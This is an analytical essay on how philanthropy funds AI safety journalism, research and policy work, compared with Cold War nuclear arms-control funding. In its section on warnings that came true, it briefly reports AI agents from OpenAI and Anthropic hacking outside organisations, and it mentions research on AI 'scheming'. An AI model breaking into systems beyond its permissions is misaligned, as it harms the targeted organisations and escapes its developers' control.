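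Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. NBC did so when its Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics such as the Future of Life Institute, which funds Tarbell. Readers of that story were better informed than NPR's listeners in 2015, who seldom heard that Ploughshares was paying both NPR and many of its guests.

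Firewalls don't cover the choice of what to fund. Until 2026, Tarbell's grants were $1,000 to $20,000 each and totaled about $400,000 over four years. In October 2026 it promised $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). NPR received the first grants, $480,000 for a video podcast and $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money. Tarbell's priorities include how AI companies and their political allies influence regulation. Safety donors influence regulation too, and it would be a good sign if NPR's new desk were as willing to investigate Coefficient Giving as OpenAI.

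AI companies also fund journalism. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI is the only funder of the latest round of a local news program, and that half of the money is in credits for OpenAI's own products. The Pulitzer Center, which pays journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate the present effects of AI, complained in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) that technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction.

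In September 2026 the Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026). Moskovitz and Tallinn were indeed early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported. But a donor who owns shares in a company may still fund people who criticise it.

The online publication Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accused AI companies of "safety-washing", which means warning that AI could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people to build it. If that is right, an alarming article can help Anthropic's reputation even if the reporter doesn't intend it to. Such an article can also lead to rules that cost Anthropic money, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings help the company overall.

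### Money against regulation

Many of the safety network's critics also have backers with a stake in the outcome. Leading the Future, a political committee that OpenAI's president helps fund, had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026).

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, attacks AI safety donors and calls for federal law to override state AI rules and for scrutiny of the fellowship programs. Its headline figure combines $5.9 billion that it counts as already spent with $37.8 billion in pledges. About 86 per cent of the total is money that donors, mainly Anthropic's founders, had promised but not yet given, and much of it may go to causes such as global health. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's use of these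 figures deceptive.

If the safety donors stopped giving, their opponents would still spend money to influence policy, though that does not make the donors' influence legitimate. A senator who sent her Horizon fellow home would still hear from the companies, and Zwetsloot argued that offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them.

### How the field forms its beliefs

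An open process also depends on whether outsiders can change the experts' minds. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how AI safety works as an epistemic community in web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a student who cares about ethics joins a campus group, reads a book on superintelligence and discovers the forums. The discussions there lead her to a job building language models, and in her spare time she reads the safety papers posted there. People like her can then write the forecasts and research that persuade the next student. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund put a lot of money into this system in 2022, and the community survived his company's bankruptcy that year.

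The study is useful for understanding how beliefs spread, but it offers little evidence about whether they are true. Medicine also spreads its beliefs by recruiting students, training them and relying on them to teach others. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out the researchers who study AI's present harms, so they can't say whether those researchers are any more open to contrary evidence than the people they did study.

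Transformer gives more specific reasons to worry. Donors with strong ties to effective altruism fund most of the organisations that train safety researchers. In Berkeley and San Francisco, researchers, grantmakers and company staff often work in the same buildings, and some live together or marry. Many publish on their own forums instead of submitting papers for outside review. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

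This closeness may have affected their choice of research. One popular subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside an AI model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers kept reinventing their methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worried that a small circle of people who already expected AI to go rogue might read too much into its behaviour.

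The researchers have a reasonable excuse for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Some academic reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But a researcher can publish today and pay two sceptics from another field to criticise the work next month. The donors could easily afford this, and it would make the network less insular without much delay.

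### What safety research leaves to others

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which mostly studies harms such as discrimination and unfair decisions. It covers 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier dataset and from the publications of 35 laboratories and various individuals. One author read all the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

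| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that manage workers | AI that improves itself | Models nobody can explain |
| No way to appeal an automated decision | AI agents that collude | Unreliable tests and benchmarks |
| Unequal environmental harm | Tampering with an AI system's rewards | Weak governance |
| Taking people's data without consent | Stated reasoning that misrepresents the real process | Malicious use |

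The division partly results from how they chose the papers. They left out safety research on particular applications, such as electrical grids, which may make the field look more abstract than it is. They also found that the two fields' abstracts have become more alike over time, and that safety papers have moved toward ethics more than ethics papers have moved toward safety. They acknowledged that AI writing tools might have caused some of this convergence by making all scientific prose sound the same.

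When an algorithm rejects a person's loan application, the remedies she lacks are an explanation and a right of appeal. Testing the most powerful models for knowledge of biological weapons won't help her. If software sets a warehouse worker's pace, he may need a labour lawyer or a sociologist more than a machine learning engineer, but Horizon was founded to place technical experts. Ethics papers also use participatory methods, which involve affected people in designing a system, but safety papers rarely do.

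The safety donors aren't obliged to pay for everything, and the older foundations' Humanity AI initiative covers some of what they leave out. But its $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving was expected to give for AI safety in 2026. Universities and governments also pay for ethics research, so the actual funding gap may be smaller. A young researcher who can work on either subject will still find it easier to get a salary in safety.

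Whether this hurts people outside AI safety depends partly on how scarce political attention is. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that technology advocates might get only "one shot" before Congress lost interest. If he was right, every hearing on extinction took time that Congress could have spent on discrimination. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic and other risks together.

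By 2026 there was some evidence for RAND's view. The Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all on the same side. Labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge and for AI companies to be accountable. Many of these allies did not share the movement's most extreme fears and had come to the subject through other complaints about AI companies, so attention to one harm seems to have drawn attention to others. This range of support is also modest evidence of public consent, though a list of famous supporters is much weaker evidence than a vote.

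Some policies would serve both fields. A law that lets independent researchers test AI models could help one team look for racial bias and another look for dangerous abilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with such shared problems and leaving the deeper moral disagreements open.

### Warnings that came true

The network has a real claim to good results, because donors had been paying people to prepare for AI systems that act outside human control when many academics considered the idea fringe. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the effective altruists' fears "speculative science fiction". When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company called in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). PBS reported that Anthropic's models had also hacked three organisations.

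The safety field's critics were also right early. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy were already doing harm in 2023, as Raji said. The hacks confirm only some of the field's warnings. AI systems have done serious things that their makers did not want, but that doesn't show how likely they are to cause human extinction.

The network also helped the companies that build these systems. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine said was for safety work, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI might have succeeded anyway, since Microsoft later put in $13 billion. Early money probably mattered more to Anthropic, which had only just started. Nobody can know what would have happened without these payments. If they sped up the race to build more powerful AI, the donors helped create some of the danger they were warning about. But the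 payments may have been worth it if they made the leading companies more careful than their rivals would have been.

A good forecasting record is a reason for Congress to take the network's next forecast seriously, but it doesn't give the network special authority over priorities. An expert who correctly predicted that AI agents would break into companies has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the next hearing should be about those agents or about workers fired by an algorithm.

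## Which lessons carry over from arms control to AI safety policy?

Governments owned every nuclear weapon, but private companies build the leading AI systems. An AI safety expert may need a company's permission to study its model while also wanting Congress to regulate that company and considering a job there. Lessons from arms control won't carry over easily if they assume that a single government both owns the technology and asks for the advice.

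The tax on foundations' lobbying also matters more for AI. It seldom limited nuclear work, because the president's officials, rather than Congress, decided most questions. Foundations may freely pay people to persuade an AI company to improve its tests, but binding rules for companies usually require a statute. AI donors therefore have even more reason than Ford had to fund fellows and studies rather than lobby for bills.

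Andrew Carnegie, Henry Ford and John D. MacArthur had all died before their foundations started their main nuclear programs, whereas the AI safety donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are alive. Both were early investors in Anthropic, and another donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A living donor can give more in an emergency but can also lose interest suddenly. Foundations whose founders had died weren't especially steady either. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, left the nuclear field after a change in its own leadership.

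Whether a donor's money comes from AI shares probably matters more than whether the donor is alive. The closest nuclear precedent for such money is the missile makers' gifts to think tanks, rather than Ford's grants to Harvard. The parallel isn't exact, because some donors of AI shares may want strict rules.

AI also moves much faster. The argument against missile defences took about eight years to go from a conference paper to a treaty, and Ford's centres had existed for 18 years when Ashton Carter briefed the senators on Soviet weapons. If Coefficient Giving's staff are right about how soon AI will transform society, a student who starts a doctorate now may finish too late, and a three-month fellowship makes more sense. If they are wrong, relying on short fellowships will leave the field with many people who have a few months' training and too few who can teach the next group, which is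 roughly the shortage that worried Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy.

Finally, Ford funded existing universities, while Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to build new institutions for problems "that no one owns". A new nonprofit can hire in weeks and has no university administration to divert its income. But it may close if its main donor leaves, and it can't offer tenure, which allowed Beverly Gage to resign from Yale's grand strategy program and keep her salary.

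### Earlier comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It sorts them into four groups: early control of a new technology, international strategy, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about how experts are funded.

Matthijs Maas argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019) that organised communities of experts can speed up arms control. The 1972 missile defence treaty and the Nunn-Lugar Act are some evidence that they can, though nobody knows how often such efforts fail. Maas was writing about military AI, which governments buy and control much as they controlled missiles. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, applies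 the same idea to AI safety more widely. The evidence is weaker there, because the experts also have to persuade companies, which don't sign treaties.

The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) argues that nuclear policy experts are well placed to help govern AI. They understand how a false alarm or a rushed decision could start a war, but they have less experience of regulating private companies. Some of them may also need new work, because their field has lost its largest donor.

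At least one AI funder has studied the nuclear case. Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, published the review of the Nunn-Lugar Act that Soskis completed in 2013. He thought his sources answered the basic questions about impact more fully than those for other cases he had studied. But they were weakest on how more than a decade of grants had shaped the whole field, which is what an AI donor would most want to know. Soskis listed Carnegie and MacArthur's total spending among the questions still to be answered. The review is therefore good evidence about how one bill passed in November 1991, but poor evidence about whether field-building usually succeeds.

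Matias, who reviewed Benjamin Wilson's book on nuclear "stability" in August 2026, draws a more hostile parallel. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" are now used as "stability" was in the Cold War. Industry insiders who control the definition can steer public debate and change the meaning when it suits them. If Congress adopts a company's definition, for example, a model might count as safe because it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, whatever else it does.

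Experts can be right about AI safety even though the word "safety" is vague. Schelling's idea of stability could be tested by the number of missiles that would survive an attack, and "safety" can be tested too if somebody names the harm and sets a limit in advance. Hatz describes such proposals, borrowed from nuclear power, which would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below fixed thresholds. Which harms get a threshold would still be a political choice.

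Matias also thinks some warnings of catastrophe may be attempts to recreate the job security of the military-industrial complex, and he would rather test the AI that people already use. He says his own argument is also about money. He wants people in government, nonprofits, universities and auditing firms to have "stable middle-class jobs" providing independent evidence about AI, as others do for medicine, cars and food. The Hugging Face hack weakens his contrast between speculative and visible harms, but his proposal doesn't depend on that contrast, because an evaluator with a secure job could report either kind.

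### Does the analogy mislead?

Many critics think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear weapons have one use, while companies use AI throughout the economy. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't easily find every copy of an AI model. Critics also point out that governments agreed nuclear weapons were dangerous after Hiroshima, and that there is no such agreement about AI. They often object to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear materials.

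Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Researchers can borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, learn from plans that failed, or point to ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. They also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good answer to people who think a comparison must supply a template. But her review excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so it probably overrepresents authors who found the comparison worthwhile.

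Her reply also doesn't address the objection that comparing AI with nuclear weapons, rather than with medicines or cars, already suggests that AI's main dangers are catastrophe and war. The AI safety donors care most about those dangers, so the analogy makes their priorities look natural. For some questions about money, drug testing may be the better comparison, because drug companies, like AI companies, have a direct interest in the results of tests on their own products.

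Lessons about how funding affects people hold despite most of these objections. An analyst whose salary depends on one grant renewal has much the same reason to keep quiet whether she studies missiles or AI models. These lessons matter even more for AI because people disagree about its dangers. Nuclear donors mostly paid experts to argue about how to prevent a disaster that everybody could imagine. AI donors also pay experts who are trying to establish how large the danger is, so a dominant donor can affect both whether the public worries and how it responds.

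### Ford's grant in today's money

In March 1973, Ford's trustees set aside $4.5 million for arms control centres, or about $35 million in October 2026 dollars. The consumer price index rose from 43.3 (US Inflation Calculator, *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U) from 1913 to 2026*) to 337.5 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026) over that period.

The table converts some other sums in the same way, using average prices for a year in the middle of any longer period.

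| Money | Amount at the time | In October 2026 dollars | Compared with Ford's 1973 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, all centres, 1973 | $4.5 million | $35 million | 1 |
| Ford's endowment for Harvard, 1977 | $4 million | $22 million | 0.6 |
| MacArthur's first seven years, from 1984 | $133 million | $395 million | 11 |
| CSET's start, 2019 | $55 million | $73 million | 2 |
| Grants to Horizon, 2022–24 | $30 million | $33 million | 1 |
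| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, 2026 | $160 million | $160 million | 5 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI commitments, August 2026 | $352 million | $352 million | 10 |

Horizon received in three years about as much as Ford set aside for all its centres. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces a similar sum for one research group in one year. Coefficient Giving committed ten times Ford's total in a single month.

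The last two rows exaggerate the difference because they include a lot of technical research, which needs expensive computers. Ford paid mainly for people, and the pay of sought-after experts has probably risen faster than prices. CSET and Horizon both work on policy, so they are more comparable to Ford's centres, and the sums they received are much nearer to what Ford gave. MacArthur's program in the 1980s spent about $56 million a year in today's money, more than CSET or Horizon has received in a typical year. In policy work, today's donors may therefore be spending on roughly the scale of the 1980s boom, rather than simply repeating Ford's experiment at ten times the size.

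### If the largest donor left

MacArthur's exit shows roughly what happens when a field loses its largest donor. The next table estimates what would happen if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety all at once, the other donors carried on as planned, and no new donors arrived. The AI totals are rough estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin* and cover technical research as well as policy.

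| | Nuclear, about 2022 | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private money | $47 million | $570 million | $1.8 billion |
| Largest donor | $15 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Money left without it | $32 million | $170 million | $820 million |
| Increase the others would need to fill the gap | 47% | 230% | 120% |

To close the gap in funding for nuclear experts, the other donors had to increase their giving by about half, and Longview soon promised two-thirds of the missing money through a new program. To replace Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety groups in 2025, the other donors would have had to more than triple their giving. Coefficient Giving probably supplies between half and three-quarters of the American money for AI safety policy work, so replacing it there would require the others to give two to four times what they give now.

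On the 2026 figures, if Coefficient Giving left, the field would still have more money than its 2025 total, but it would depend more on the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is expected to give $250 million, and its share of the field's funding would rise from about 14 per cent to 31 per cent. When MacArthur left nuclear arms control, its grantees turned to Carnegie and Longview, neither of which makes weapons. Many AI experts would have to turn to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, or go to work for an AI company.

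The assumption that other donors would carry on is also weaker for AI, because a sharp fall in AI shares would make the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Tallinn poorer at the same time. Stan writes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI systems is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". After such a fall, that scrutiny would be hardest to fund just when companies short of money were most tempted to cut corners.

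### What the safeguards would cost

Having several independent donors is the best protection, and probably the hardest to arrange. Carnegie, for example, paid for work on abolishing nuclear weapons that MacArthur later wouldn't support. But each donor needs staff who can judge the work, and applicants have to write more proposals. The nuclear consortium that Carnegie now coordinates received nearly 500 applications for 12 awards.

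Skilled grantmakers are scarce in AI too. By Hazell's estimates, the average grantmaker will soon direct at least $17 million a year. Some AI groups, such as FAR.AI, have several backers, but donors can coordinate so closely that they stop being independent. Toma describes nuclear funders who had shared information for decades through a working group. Sharing information helps funders avoid gaps, but it can spread a bad opinion of an applicant as easily as a good one.

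Governments can provide another source of funding. In the 1960s, several European countries set up peace research institutes in cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt. The institutes kept going after the Cold War, while American centres lost their donors. Britain's AI Security Institute now plays a similar role in AI research. But governments can also interfere with the research they fund. After WikiLeaks published secret American documents in 2010, the Pentagon banned its grantees from using them, and the political scientist Jason Lyall lost access to declassified data for nearly a year.

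Core support lets experts change what they study as circumstances change, but it also makes it harder for a donor to stop funding poor work. Toma, who favours large and flexible grants, warns that some funders keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support", paying enough to keep it open but not enough to do anything well. Coefficient Giving's grants of two or three years to Redwood Research and Epoch AI provide some of the same security as core support, but three years is short if the recipient has no other large donor.

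An endowment protects experts for longer but costs far more. Employing ten policy specialists at $153,000 each, the first-year cost of a Horizon fellow, takes about $1.5 million a year. At a yield of 4 per cent, that requires an endowment of about $38 million, slightly more than Ford's entire 1973 appropriation in today's money. The same $38 million would employ 50 people for five years. That is the better choice if the next five years will decide how AI turns out, but the endowment pays for more work in total if the problem lasts for more than 25 years.

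No major AI safety funder appears to have endowed a policy centre with enforceable terms, and GiveWell reports that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funder, wants to spend its assets more quickly. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to having an endowment, because Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency. A donor who endowed a centre could avoid repeating Cornell's broken promise by naming someone with the right to sue if the terms were broken. The centre would also have to sell any AI shares promptly.

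Disclosure is much easier, and it would have helped NPR's listeners judge the praise for the Iran deal in 2015. AI donors disclose their funding inconsistently. The Tarbell Center asks newsrooms to mention its support, but more than half of Horizon's money came through funds that hide the original donor. With full disclosure, some donors would lose their privacy and hostile newspapers would have more to write about, which may be why some donors prefer not to be named.

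Matias is also concerned about experts who keep their own investments and consulting secret. In AI, the equivalent of Hans Bethe's consulting fees would be a think tank researcher's shares in the AI company where she used to work. If she became an ordinary Horizon fellow in the Senate, its rules wouldn't require her to disclose those shares, because her pay would be below the threshold. Donors could require every grantee to publish its staff's holdings in AI companies. That would cost almost nothing, though it might put off some of the people who know the companies best.

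The evidence for paying dissenters is weaker. MacArthur's final $4.3 million in grants for challenging deterrence theory led to only "some" progress. Team B shows the risk of choosing all the critics from one side. A donor may also fund critics to keep them quiet.

Funding critics of AI safety work would cost donors little. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 spending on AI safety is $10 million, more than twice what MacArthur spent on its challenge to nuclear deterrence. Toma advised nuclear funders to ask whether an approach could upset the way the field thinks, and not just whether they agreed with it. Coefficient Giving already pays for some criticism of the AI safety field through Transformer. It could go further by letting a panel of outside academics choose the critics, so that its own staff could not pick mild ones. Donors could also pay for joint evaluations, as Ford,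 MacArthur and Carnegie did in 2002, when they commissioned a study of how politically effective the American groups working on nuclear dangers had been.

The lesson that donors should plan their exits has the most direct support in the nuclear record. Even with three years' notice, most of MacArthur's core grantees hadn't found any replacement money by the end. A donor might therefore also promise a closing grant at the start. If an organisation spends $5 million a year and gets 80 per cent of it from one donor, promising one more year of that support would tie up $4 million that the donor could otherwise spend on new work.

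No AI funder seems to have published terms like these, though Resolution's agreement at least makes clear how much of the money is firm. Coefficient Giving offers grants for career development and transition, and could promise them to people whose employers it stops funding.
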